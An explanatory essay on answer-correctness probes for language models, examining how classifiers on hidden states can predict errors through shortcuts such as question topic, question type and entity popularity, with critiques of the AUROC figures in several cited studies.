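# Shortcuts in answer-correctness probes: when a classifier on a language model's hidden states predicts errors without reading what the model knows

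## How a correctness probe works and how it can succeed for the wrong reason

A correctness probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a language model's answer to a question is right. Its only input is a list of numbers from inside the model, saved while the model processed the question or wrote the answer. Researchers build these probes to flag likely errors, which would take very little extra computation because the model computes the numbers anyway. Researchers also use probes to study whether a model internally represents an answer as false while giving it.

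Probes often score well, but a good score is more direct evidence that a probe is useful in practice than that it detects what the model knows. A probe can predict errors from anything that tends to accompany them in the test data, such as the subject of the question or the length of the answer. Such a feature is a shortcut if it predicts correctness in a dataset without reflecting what the model knows about the particular question.

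### Building the probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector for each token, called a hidden state. Llama 2-7b, a fairly small model, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used a method typical of the field. They put questions from ten datasets with known answers, including the trivia collection TriviaQA, to four open models from the Mistral and Llama 3 families, which answered in free text. An automatic rule then graded each answer, counting it as right if the reference answer appeared in it before any wrong alternative. On one dataset the rule marked too many right answers wrong, so the researchers used a language model as the grader there. This right-or-wrong grade is the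 correctness label. It serves both to train the probe and to score it, so any flaw in the grading affects both steps.

Next they saved a hidden state for each answer, which meant choosing a layer and a token. They chose the layer that gave the best results on a validation set. (Strictly, they saved the output of one component of the layer; preliminary comparisons with other components showed no significant difference.) The token could be the last one in the question, before the model has written anything, or the last one in the answer, after it has finished. Orgad and colleagues also tried the token that contains the substance of the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

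The probe itself was a logistic classifier, which turns a hidden state into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is right. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimize the sum of −log p over the right answers and −log(1 − p) over the wrong answers, plus a penalty on large weights. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along that direction a hidden state lies.

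This procedure doesn't require the probe to detect what the model knows. Training finds whatever direction in the hidden states best separates right answers from wrong ones in the training questions. If the model is bad at history and a direction separates history questions from science questions, the probe can use that direction to predict errors.

### Scoring the probe

The last step is to score the probe on held-out questions, meaning questions that played no part in the fitting. The usual measure is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve; some papers write AUC. It is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer gets a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. To compute it, form every possible pair of one right answer and one wrong answer, and count:

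AUROC = (pairs where the right answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no cutoff between "probably right" and "probably wrong". The guessing level also stays the same whatever the model's overall error rate, which makes AUROC easier to compare across datasets than plain accuracy. But the right and wrong answers in a pair usually belong to different questions, so a probe can score well by distinguishing between questions, even if it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

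On TriviaQA, with the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7b, Orgad and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.71 at the last token of the answer and 0.85 at the token that carries its substance. The probe already reached 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had produced any answer. Orgad and colleagues took this early signal to reflect the model's general ability to answer the question. This is possible because the model always chose its most probable next token, so its answer was already determined when the question ended, and the hidden state at that point could carry some trace of whether the answer would be correct. But the probe might also score 0.76 if the hidden state carried only the kind of question.

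### How researchers read the early results

The best-known version of this claim comes from Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They argued that a language model needs some internal representation of whether a sentence is true to predict well what follows it. After a false sentence such as "The sun orbits the Earth", the text is likely to continue with a remark that people once believed this, while after a true one it is more likely to move on to other planets. The model might still produce falsehoods, because it writes one token at a time and can start a sentence that it has no good way to complete.

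To test this, they assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, they wrote true sentences from the rows of a table of facts and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a small neural network on the hidden states for five topics and tested it on the sixth. With the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2-7b. The same kind of classifier reached about 54% on sentence embeddings from BERT, an older and smaller language model, and prompting OPT-6.7b to label the statements itself was no more accurate.

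This design has two strengths. Half the statements were true, so knowing a statement's topic did not help, and testing on an unseen topic blocked any rule that applied only to, say, cities. But most of the experiment did not concern the model's own errors, because the classifier was judging statements supplied by humans or ChatGPT. Only 245 test statements came from OPT-6.7b itself. On those, accuracy fell to between 56% and 64% depending on the layer, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.76, compared with 0.60 for BERT. Using some of these statements to adjust the decision threshold raised the best accuracy to 71%. Azaria and Mitchell concluded that a model might "know" when a statement it has just generated is false, though their title uses the verb without quotation marks.

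Orgad and colleagues used the models' own answers throughout, so their evidence bears more directly on the claim. They took their probes' success as a sign that language models encode more information about the truthfulness of their own output than earlier work had recognised. Two further experiments complicate this interpretation in opposite directions.

In one experiment, Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another. Most of the probe's test scores stayed above 0.5, but they rarely beat a simple baseline computed from the scores the model assigns to its output tokens. Transfer worked mainly between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues inferred that models have several separate encodings of truthfulness, each tied to a skill. But a probe that had learned shortcuts specific to its training set would also transfer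 badly, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

The other experiment supports the claim more strongly. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to pick one. Accuracy rose on all three datasets tested, by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer across repeated attempts. Because all 30 answers respond to the same question, its topic cannot explain the probe's choice, but features of the answers still could.

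When both papers appeared, researchers commonly took a probe's success as evidence of something like self-knowledge. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, objected that probe scores mix two kinds of information. Question-side information is what any competent reader could extract from the question, such as its topic or type. Model-specific information depends on the model's own knowledge or computation, and a reader cannot recover it from the text. Only model-specific information can support the claim that a model knows when it is wrong.

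### A predictor that sees only the topic

Seo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that is strong in science and weak in history. Some invented numbers show how well a predictor can do using only that difference between subjects.

Suppose a model answers 100 science questions and gets 80 right, then answers 100 history questions and gets 30 right. A predictor given only the topic scores every science answer 0.8 and every history answer 0.3. Pairing each of the 110 right answers with each of the 90 wrong ones gives 110 × 90 = 9,900 pairs.

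| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Number of pairs | Share of all pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | History | 80 × 70 = 5,600 | 0.566 | Right answer scores higher |
| Science | Science | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | 0.162 | Tie |
| History | History | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | 0.212 | Tie |
| History | Science | 30 × 20 = 600 | 0.061 | Wrong answer scores higher |

The correctly ordered pairs contribute 0.566. The tied pairs make up 0.374 of the total and each count as half, which adds 0.187. The AUROC is therefore about 0.75.

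Two other common checks, accuracy and calibration, would not reveal the problem either. Treating every science answer as right and every history answer as wrong gives 150 correct predictions out of 200, or 75%, compared with 55% for calling every answer right. The scores are also perfectly calibrated. For example, exactly 80% of the answers that receive 0.8 are right. Yet the predictor cannot distinguish between any two history questions, so its AUROC on history questions alone is 0.5.

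In this example, a weak ability to sort answers within each topic adds little to the overall score. A probe that always ranks science above history and also sorts answers within each topic with an AUROC of 0.60 would score 0.566 + 0.374 × 0.60, or about 0.79, overall. Someone who saw only the 0.79 could not tell that topic alone accounts for 0.75 of it.

The topic-only predictor does contain a fact about this particular model, that it is bad at history, but that fact comes from the correctness labels in the training set. A person who had seen the model's past results could make the same predictions by reading the questions, with no access to its hidden states. That person could not say which 30 of the 100 history answers were right. To support a claim that the model knows about its own errors, a probe would have to distinguish those 30 answers from the other 70.

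Seo and colleagues found that a predictor given only the question text reached an AUROC close to or above 0.70 on most of the datasets they tested.

### Where shortcuts come from

It helps to sort shortcuts by where the misleading feature sits, because the location determines which control can expose it.

A probe can use features of the question as shortcuts, including its topic, its type, its general difficulty, and the fame of the person or place it asks about. For example, a blind guess has a 50% chance of being right when a question offers two options and almost no chance when the question is open, so a probe can predict correctness better by recognising the form of the question. A control baseline, which is a predictor with no access to the model's internals, can measure how well these features predict correctness when it is given only the question.

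A probe that takes its hidden state after the answer can use the answer's form as well as its content. The clearest example is a refusal such as "I don't know", which a grader marks as wrong and a classifier can easily spot, so Orgad and colleagues removed refusals. They also kept only responses from which they could extract a definite short answer, so that the probe could not exploit a correlation between malformed answers and wrong ones. Length is harder to deal with, since it may be related both to how often answers are right and to how often the grader grades them accurately. Taking the hidden state before the answer keeps the probe from using the answer's text. Seo and colleagues prefer that design because after the answer the task may turn into reading comprehension, but the probe can still use shortcuts in the question.

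A shortcut can come from how someone built the dataset or its labels. Seo and colleagues give the example of Daniel Bernoulli, for whom an answer key lists only physics as his field. A model that answers "mathematics" is also right, but the grader marks it wrong. If such gaps cluster in certain kinds of question, a probe can learn to predict "wrong" for those kinds, which matches the labels but misjudges the answers. Prewritten false answers may also contain traces of the method that produced them, which a classifier can detect. Testing a predictor without access to hidden states may reveal these traces, but incomplete answer keys require regrading because they distort the score of every predictor.

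These shortcuts overlap. A yes-or-no question tends to get a short answer, so a feature of the question can also appear as a feature of the answer. An answer key that omits some correct answers may affect one topic more than another.

### Why random labels do not catch them

An older, well-known safeguard against misreading probes comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high score means that the hidden states contain the property or only that the probe has learned the task on its own. They studied probes for grammatical properties, such as part of speech, on ELMo, an early language model.

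Their remedy was a second task with meaningless labels. In the part-of-speech version, they assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. No grammatical rule can recover these assignments, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. High selectivity means the probe does well on the real task and has little capacity to memorise.

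A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored almost the same on the real task, 97.3%, but it also reached 92.8% on the random tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. These results are a good reason to prefer a plain logistic classifier, or at least a small network, for correctness probes too.

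These controls do not detect reliance on topic. If we shuffle the correctness labels among the 200 questions from the example, each topic will have about 55 right answers in 100, so the topic-only predictor's accuracy will drop from 75% to roughly 55%. The predictor therefore counts as selective, since it does well on the real labels and cannot fit the random ones. It passes because it memorises nothing and relies on a real property of the questions. Topic correlates with correctness in this dataset, and the correlation carries over to held-out questions on the same two topics.

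The control task is also much less informative for questions than for words. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can beat chance on the control task only for words that also occurred in training. Common words usually appear in both training and test data, but test questions are normally new. If each question has its own random label, every probe will therefore score at chance on held-out data, whatever features it uses.

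Azaria and Mitchell ran a similar check. Their classifier for OPT-6.7b reached 86.4% accuracy on its training data with the true labels, but only 62.5% after they shuffled the labels. They concluded that the classifier could not simply memorise the data and had to be exploiting structure in it. That inference is sound, but the structure could include a regularity in how the false statements were produced.

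A control task, which trains a probe on random labels, can expose a shortcut when the labels follow the suspect feature. Hewitt and Liang assigned a random label to each word, and their results suggested that probes on ELMo's first layer owed part of their accuracy to recognising individual words. One could similarly assign a random label to each topic. A probe on a modern model's hidden states would very likely learn those labels easily, which would show that topic is available to the probe, but not that its correctness predictions depend on it. Testing for that dependence requires either measuring how well topic alone predicts correctness or testing the probe in cases where topic cannot help.

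## Question topic and type: predicting a model's errors with a small sentence encoder

Researchers can test how well the question alone predicts a model's errors by training a predictor only on questions. Seo and colleagues did this for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and compared the result with a probe on the model's hidden states. They then changed the datasets to remove some of the clues in the questions and scored both predictors again.

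### What the question gives away

They began by looking for shortcuts in datasets of short factual questions, which the model has to answer from memory. They describe three main shortcuts.

Incomplete answer keys are the most common problem. The Daniel Bernoulli question comes from ParaRel, a collection of simple facts with many other questions about a person's field of work. A probe that has learned to predict "wrong" for all these questions would lose its advantage if somebody completed the key. In another dataset, SimpleQuestions, a question asks for "a TV action show", but the key lists only one title. Mintaka, a set of 20,000 crowdsourced questions, largely avoids the problem by adding conditions until only one answer fits. For example, one question about a film's director also specifies where he studied.

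Topic is a strong clue on ParaRel, where LLaMA-3-8B's success rates for individual topics lie towards 0% or 100% instead of clustering around 50%.

The type of question also affects the odds. LLaMA-3-8B answered 73% of Mintaka's yes-or-no questions correctly but only 40% of those that ask for a number. HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining two facts, includes "comparison" questions that offer a choice between two options. (Seo and colleagues print success rates of 85% for comparison questions and 68% for the rest. Both can't be right, since elsewhere they put the model's overall success rate on HotpotQA at about 33%.)

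They give further examples, such as questions whose answers change over time ("How old is Barack Obama?"). They expect that others remain undiscovered, so they wanted a measure that doesn't require listing every shortcut first.

### When the question fixes the label

The question makes one label more likely in the cases above, but it completely determines the label in SelfAware, a dataset for testing whether models know their own limits.

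*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduces SelfAware, a dataset of 1,032 unanswerable and 2,337 answerable questions. Yin, Sun and colleagues collected 2,858 candidate questions from sites such as Quora and kept those that all three annotators judged unanswerable. These include questions of personal preference, philosophical questions, speculation about the future, unresolved scientific questions and arithmetic problems with missing information. The answerable questions come from three existing datasets and were chosen for being closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones. A model scores well if it expresses uncertainty about the unanswerable questions but not the answerable ones.

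Seo and colleagues object that this tests reading comprehension. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" counts as unanswerable for any model or person, however much they know about mountains. Since the label doesn't depend on what the respondent knows, the task involves no self-awareness as Seo and colleagues define it.

Results from Yin and colleagues support the objection. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 had the highest F1 of the models they tested, 75.47. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Two human volunteers averaged 84.93. But GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of the answerable questions correctly. If it had correctly said that it didn't know the other answers, SelfAware would have counted each admission as a mistake. Yin and colleagues assumed that models had the knowledge to answer these questions because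 the answers are on Wikipedia, but GPT-4's accuracy makes that assumption hard to defend.

SelfAware tests whether a model declines questions that have no definite answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, describes SelfAware as a benchmark of self-knowledge but reports only how often models decline the unanswerable questions. A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on that measure.

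### Measuring the question's contribution

Seo and colleagues compute a measure they call the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). They first collect LLaMA-3-8B's answers to a set of questions and label each answer correct or incorrect. They then feed only the text of each question to sBERT, an encoder that turns a sentence into a single vector, and train a classifier on those vectors to predict the labels. The AQE is the classifier's score on held-out questions.

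The encoder has 22.7 million parameters, about 350 times fewer than LLaMA-3-8B. Seo and colleagues argue that it can recognise a question's topic and type but is too small to hold much factual knowledge. The little it holds should therefore be unrelated to LLaMA's knowledge. The classifier still learns general facts about LLaMA from the labels, such as a weakness in history, and these count as question-side information in AQE.

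For comparison, they trained a probe on LLaMA's hidden state at the point where the answer begins. Both classifiers are small neural networks of the same design, with two intermediate layers of 100 and 30 units. For the probe, the researchers also chose which of LLaMA's layers to use, based on accuracy on validation data. They then estimated the contribution of model-specific information by subtraction:

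model-specific contribution ≈ AUROC of the probe − AQE

They justify this with Shapley analysis, a method for dividing a joint result among the factors that produced it. With two factors, the Shapley value of the model-specific information M, alongside the question-side information Q, would be

½ × [A(M) − A(nothing)] + ½ × [A(M and Q) − A(Q)]

where A is the AUROC that a predictor reaches with the information in brackets. Seo and colleagues use only the second bracket. Computing the first would require a predictor that has the model-specific information and no question-side information, and hidden states contain both. As a result, the subtraction assigns to the question anything that both sources could have predicted. If LLaMA's hidden states contained a real sign that it remembers little history, the subtraction would largely miss it, because the topic predicts the same errors.

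### Results

The table gives the results for LLaMA-3-8B in AUROC points (AUROC multiplied by 100), so guessing scores 50. The differences come from the unrounded scores. Seo and colleagues made the Explain dataset, which calls for longer answers, by asking for explanations of about 15,000 subjects, such as Winston Churchill.

| Dataset and version | Encoder (AQE) | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
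| ParaRel, same topics in training and test | 82.6 | 88.8 | 6.2 |
| ParaRel, new topics in test | 57.6 | 70.3 | 12.8 |
| Mintaka, original | 66.7 | 77.1 | 10.4 |
| Mintaka, no yes-or-no or numerical questions | 64.1 | 75.7 | 11.6 |
| Mintaka, as above, with new topics in test | 61.6 | 72.8 | 11.2 |
| HotpotQA, original | 70.1 | 80.6 | 10.4 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 55.4 | 73.2 | 17.8 |
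| Explain, original | 69.4 | 84.7 | 15.3 |
| Explain, new topics in test | 61.9 | 68.6 | 6.7 |

The problem is clearest on ParaRel. When the same topics appear in training and test, the encoder beats guessing by 32.6 points, and the probe beats guessing by 38.8.

The encoder's score is encouraging for someone who only wants to flag likely errors. *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?*, by Watson, Cho and Srishankar, presents a predictor built for this purpose, which estimates the risk of error from the query alone, without running a language model. But a predictor that depends on topic is reliable only on topics like those in its training data.

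To test that dependence, Seo and colleagues used a split of ParaRel from *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), a paper on training models to say when they are unsure. The split puts 15 topics in one group and 16 in another. A probe trained on the first group scored only 70.3 on the second, while the encoder fell to 57.6, not far above guessing. The probe's advantage grew from 6.2 points to 12.8. Seo and colleagues read this kind of increase as a sign that probes draw more on model-specific information when clues in the question are weaker.

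Explain does not fit that reading, since separating the topics more than halved the probe's advantage. Mintaka barely fits it. Removing the yes-or-no and numerical questions from Mintaka lowered the encoder's score by less than three points, so question type accounts for little of that score. Removing the comparison questions from HotpotQA lowered the encoder's score by about 15 points.

The results were similar for LLaMA-3-70B, a larger model of the same family. On ParaRel, the encoder scored 86.0 and the probe 89.9 with shared topics. With new topics, they scored 53.3 and 68.7, so the difference rose from 3.9 to 15.4. On Explain, the difference fell from 16.0 to 8.9.

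### Errors in the published tables

Some of these differences do not match the ones that Seo and colleagues report. For the original version of Mintaka, they report a difference of 8.54, but their scores of 77.09 and 66.67 differ by 10.42. All three differences they report for hidden-state methods on this version imply an encoder score of 68.55. This is probably a copying error, since their tables also list 68.55 as the encoder's accuracy on HaluEval, a different dataset. The error affects the argument because it makes the difference on Mintaka appear to grow from 8.5 to 11.2 after both changes to the dataset, when the corrected growth is from 10.4 to 11.2. The original test set has only 2,152 questions, so each AUROC has a standard error of about one point.

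HotpotQA has a similar problem. One table lists the encoder's AUROC on the original version as 70.14, and another lists it as 68.37, which is also the value for HaluEval. In the second table, the shares of right and wrong answers add up to 104.8%, so 70.14 looks more trustworthy. Using 70.14 lowers the difference on the original version from the printed 12.2 to 10.4. For the 70B model on ParaRel, the printed difference of 2.90 should be 3.90.

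The large difference in AUROC on HotpotQA without comparison questions also needs caution. The difference in accuracy is tiny, with the probe at 76.3% and the encoder at 76.0%. The encoder's accuracy is also hard to reconcile with its reported AUROC of 55.4. About 71% of the model's answers in this version are wrong, so the encoder is about five percentage points more accurate than a constant prediction of "wrong". That would require an AUROC of at least 59, unless the encoder's scores ranked answers worse than chance on one side of the cutoff. If the AUROC is the figure in error, the true difference in AUROC is smaller than 17.8.

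These errors weaken the case that the probe's advantage consistently grows as shortcuts disappear, but they don't affect the finding that a small encoder predicts LLaMA's mistakes well on ParaRel.

### How far to trust the subtraction

The subtraction treats AUROC points as if they added up, and they don't. The same signal is worth fewer points to a predictor that is already doing well. A standard model of signal detection shows the size of the effect. Suppose that the question-side and model-specific signals are independent, that each follows normal curves of equal spread for right and wrong answers, and that the predictor combines them optimally. Convert each AUROC, as a fraction, to z, the point below which that fraction of a standard normal curve lies. Then

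z²(combined) = z²(question-side) + z²(model-specific)

A model-specific signal that would score 70 by itself would raise the score by 13.6 points when added to question-side information that scores 57.6, but by only 3.3 points when added to question-side information that scores 82.6. The subtraction therefore understates model-specific information most where question-side information is strong, as on ParaRel with shared topics.

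This could account for the whole increase on ParaRel. With the actual scores, the formula implies a model-specific signal of about 78 with shared topics and 69 with new ones, so the signal becomes weaker while the difference doubles. The implied signal also falls on the other datasets, from 73 to 70 on Mintaka after both changes, from 75 to 73 on HotpotQA and from 81 to 65 on Explain. The formula's assumptions are too crude to make these numbers better estimates of what LLaMA knows about itself, but they show that a larger difference need not mean the probe is using more model-specific information. In a similar comparison, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that adding hidden states to features of the question raised AUROC by about 0.05. The paper rightly makes no claim about what share of the hidden states' information concerns difficulty.

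Another weakness, the encoder's small size, pushes the estimate up. A small encoder can recognise a history question but may not register that a name in it is obscure or that the question is unusually hard. LLaMA's hidden states probably carry some of this information, which a knowledgeable reader could also get from the question. Whatever the encoder misses stays in the difference and counts as model-specific. A larger encoder would miss less, but it would also share more of LLaMA's factual knowledge and so might remove some information that Seo and colleagues want to keep. The encoder's near-chance score on HotpotQA without comparison questions is therefore ambiguous, because the remaining questions may contain few clues to LLaMA's errors or may contain clues that this encoder cannot detect.

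Separating the topics removes one shortcut but also changes what the classifiers train on, which can raise or lower the estimate. Hidden states for unfamiliar topics may look different from those in training, so a probe could lose a genuine signal of ignorance along with the shortcut, and this would lower the estimate. Such a loss is plausible because Orgad and colleagues found that probes transferred mainly between tasks requiring similar skills.

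The encoder's classifier faces the same change, and its fall to 57.6 shows that what it learned from one group of topics does not carry over to the other. LLaMA may still do better on some of the new topics than on others. If its hidden states represent topics in a way that generalises better than the encoder's, a probe could benefit from this, and the difference would overstate model-specific information. Training on all topics and computing AUROC separately within each one would avoid both problems, since the training data would stay the same and ranking one topic above another would not raise a probe's score.

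The comparison on ParaRel with shared topics may also favour the probe. Zhang and colleagues' division has 5,584 test questions on the training topics, and Seo and colleagues list a validation set of exactly that size. If these are the same questions, Seo and colleagues chose the probe's layer using the questions they later scored it on. Both the 88.8 and the 6.2-point difference would then be slightly too high.

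### A single number that cannot name the topic

Seo and colleagues also tried predicting errors from a single confidence score, the average of the probabilities that LLaMA assigns to its leading candidates for the first token of the answer. They reasoned that one number can carry little information about a question's topic. They instructed the model to answer in one word, because otherwise it often starts by repeating the subject of the question, and its confidence in that repetition has little to do with whether it knows the answer.

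On ParaRel with shared topics, the confidence score reached only 69.2, far below the probe's 88.8. With new topics it reached 73.1, slightly above the probe's 70.3, and the gap was wider for the 70B model (74.5 against 68.7). The confidence score also did better than the probe on the most restricted version of Mintaka (75.5 against 72.8), but worse on Explain with new topics (62.3 against 68.6).

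The confidence score is stable on ParaRel, which suggests that it depends less on topic than the probe does. It can still reflect question-side information, because a yes-or-no question leaves few plausible first tokens, and this can affect confidence whether or not the model knows the answer. Seo and colleagues do not report a subtraction for this score, since a full sentence vector would be a poor match for a single number.

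### The same comparison on other models

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) ran an independent check on models of one to four billion parameters, comparing a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt with four control baselines. The simplest baseline used word counts from the question. The second used numerical features of the text, the third added the topic, and the fourth added a category for whether the fact was well known, obscure or too recent for the model to have learned. Kazei reports the probe's accuracy minus that of the best baseline, in percentage points, so the result is not directly comparable with the AUROC differences above.

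For Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, the hidden state added 2.4 points on 784 questions that Kazei assembled, which was within the variation between repeated splits of the data. On the obscure facts alone, the probe did 2.5 points worse than the best baseline. Picking the best of 29 layers also gives the probe a slight advantage, and Kazei cautions against treating margins of about one point as evidence.

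On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, Llama 3.2 3B's hidden states added 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. Model size doesn't explain the gap, because the larger Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8. Refusals don't explain it either, because about 83% of Llama's advantage remained when Kazei excluded them from the evaluation. Kazei suggests training as a possible cause. Meta taught Llama 3 models to refuse questions that they tended to answer confidently and wrongly, and there is nothing similar in the published descriptions of the other models. This is only a correlation across a few models, but it suggests that how much a probe can add depends heavily on the model.

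How convincing the 24.9 points are also depends on the strength of the baselines. PopQA includes both famous and little-known subjects, and a word-counting classifier cannot estimate how famous a name is if the name never appeared in its training questions. A language model's training text often includes the name, so part of Llama's advantage could come from information about how familiar each subject is.

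## Entity popularity: telling a familiar subject from a correct answer

Language models learn a fact more reliably when their training text repeats it, so they tend to give better answers about famous people and places than about obscure ones. A predictor can therefore use the fame of a question's subject to predict whether the answer is correct. Text-only baselines often fail to detect fame for names absent from their training data, so a probe that responded only to fame could beat them and appear to have model-specific information.

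A subject's popularity is a fact about the world that anyone can look up, such as how many people view its Wikipedia page. Familiarity is how well a particular model has learned the subject. Researchers can't observe familiarity directly, so they usually approximate it with popularity.

### How well popularity predicts correctness

Much of the research on this relationship builds on the PopQA dataset, which Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They sampled facts of 16 types from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. They turned these into about 14,000 questions, using one fixed template per relation, so two questions about the director of a film differ only in the film's title. They measured popularity by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

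The correlation between the logarithm of popularity and correctness was roughly 0.4 for GPT-3 davinci-003 and about 0.1 for the much smaller GPT-Neo 1.3B. Larger models improved mostly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-3 davinci-003 answered 19% correctly, compared with 15% for a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters. The exception was questions asking for a country, where accuracy was high regardless of the subject's popularity. Mallen and colleagues suggest that models can often guess the country from the subject's name.

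The relationship also varies among newer models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compares three popularity bands of 200 entities each, measuring popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about an entity. For DeepSeek V3.2, precision (the share of the model's claims that are correct) and recall (the share of the reference facts that it produces) both rose with popularity. For GPT-5.4, recall rose from 0.34 to 0.47 but precision fell from 0.69 to 0.62. Ranking GPT-5.4's claims by the popularity of their subjects would put them in slightly the wrong order. Researchers therefore have to measure how well popularity predicts correctness for each model they probe.

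### When a familiar subject gets a wrong answer

Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". He was born in Honolulu, but he lived and worked in Chicago for years, and a lot of text mentions him and the city together. The same association would produce a correct answer to a question about where he worked as a community organiser. A detector that checks only whether the model is recalling something it learned about Obama will label both answers correct. A popularity score can't distinguish them either, because Obama's page views are the same for every question about him.

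The birthplace example comes from Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling learned information about the subject, and that this differs from whether the answer is true. (They contrast the birthplace error with "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago", which they count as correct. He actually studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught in Chicago.)

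The test of this argument used people from Wikidata and four relations that usually have one checkable answer: father, mother, spouse and date of birth. The resulting 12,293 prompts had forms such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". LLaMA-3-8B completed 3,506 of them correctly, according to an automatic matching rule backed up by a language model grader.

They then divided the errors by how much each answer depended on the subject's name. Attention is the part of a language model that moves information from one token to another. The researchers blocked attention from the tokens of the name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. If P and Q are the probabilities for the next token before and after the block, and M is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

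JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

where the sums run over all possible tokens. It is zero when the block changes nothing. Cheang and colleagues called an error associated if its divergence exceeded the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. LLaMA made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

This is an imperfect way to detect a learned association. A name also gives clues to its language or country of origin, which affects what the father's name is likely to be. Blocking attention hides those clues too, so some errors may count as associated even though the model had learned nothing about the person. But the popularity figures suggest that the division mostly works as intended. In the least popular of three bands, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most popular band, these figures were 52%,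 14% and 34%. Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of all errors in the least popular band and 29% in the most popular.

Cheang and colleagues next examined how information flows through the model. They start from an account of factual recall in which early layers add attributes to the subject's hidden states, attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token, and later layers extract the answer. They disrupted each stage separately, by corrupting the subject's hidden states, blocking attention five layers at a time, or corrupting the last token's hidden state. Each disruption affected associated errors much as it affected correct answers, and affected unassociated errors less. They acknowledge that the attention result partly follows from how they defined the groups of answers, but the other two disruptions provide a separate check.

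The hidden states fit this account. By layer 25, the last-token states of different correct answers pointed in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.2. Associated errors had about the same similarity. Unassociated errors stayed at about 0.5, probably because little information about the subject had reached the last token and the prompt wording that many questions share still dominated.

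### Detection scores for each kind of error

Cheang and colleagues trained separate detectors for the two kinds of error, each on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors. They tested on 200 of each and averaged the results over five random splits. The table shows AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Predictor | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
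| Probe on the subject's hidden states | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

For unassociated errors, page views alone score within 0.06 of the best probe. Unassociated errors make up 84% of LLaMA's errors, so on the original mix of questions page views would score about 0.84 × 0.87 + 0.16 × 0.48 = 0.81. A single probe that matched both of the last-token results would score about 0.89. This score would look like strong evidence that the model knows when it is wrong, although the probe would do much worse on the errors that page views can't predict.

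Results for Mistral-7B were similar, with 0.92 and 0.63 for the probe on the last token. (The paper prints two different sets of Mistral scores for popularity and for the subject's hidden states, so LLaMA gives the safer comparison.)

The score of 0.69 for associated errors is too low for reliable error detection but clearly above chance. Popularity doesn't explain it, since popularity scores 0.48 on the same comparison, but two other factors unrelated to truth might.

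The cutoff that defines the groups could explain the probe's score of 0.69. Every associated error lies above the average divergence for correct answers, while many correct answers lie below it. Suppose half of the correct answers lie below it, and the other half have the same spread of divergences as the associated errors. A predictor that treated larger divergence as a sign of error would then rank associated errors above the lower half every time and above the upper half about half the time, for an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A probe could therefore reach 0.69 by estimating how strongly the answer depends on the name. An effect that large seems unlikely, because the probe on attention, the one closest to the quantity behind the cutoff, scored only 0.58. Matching associated errors with correct answers of equal divergence would remove the doubt.

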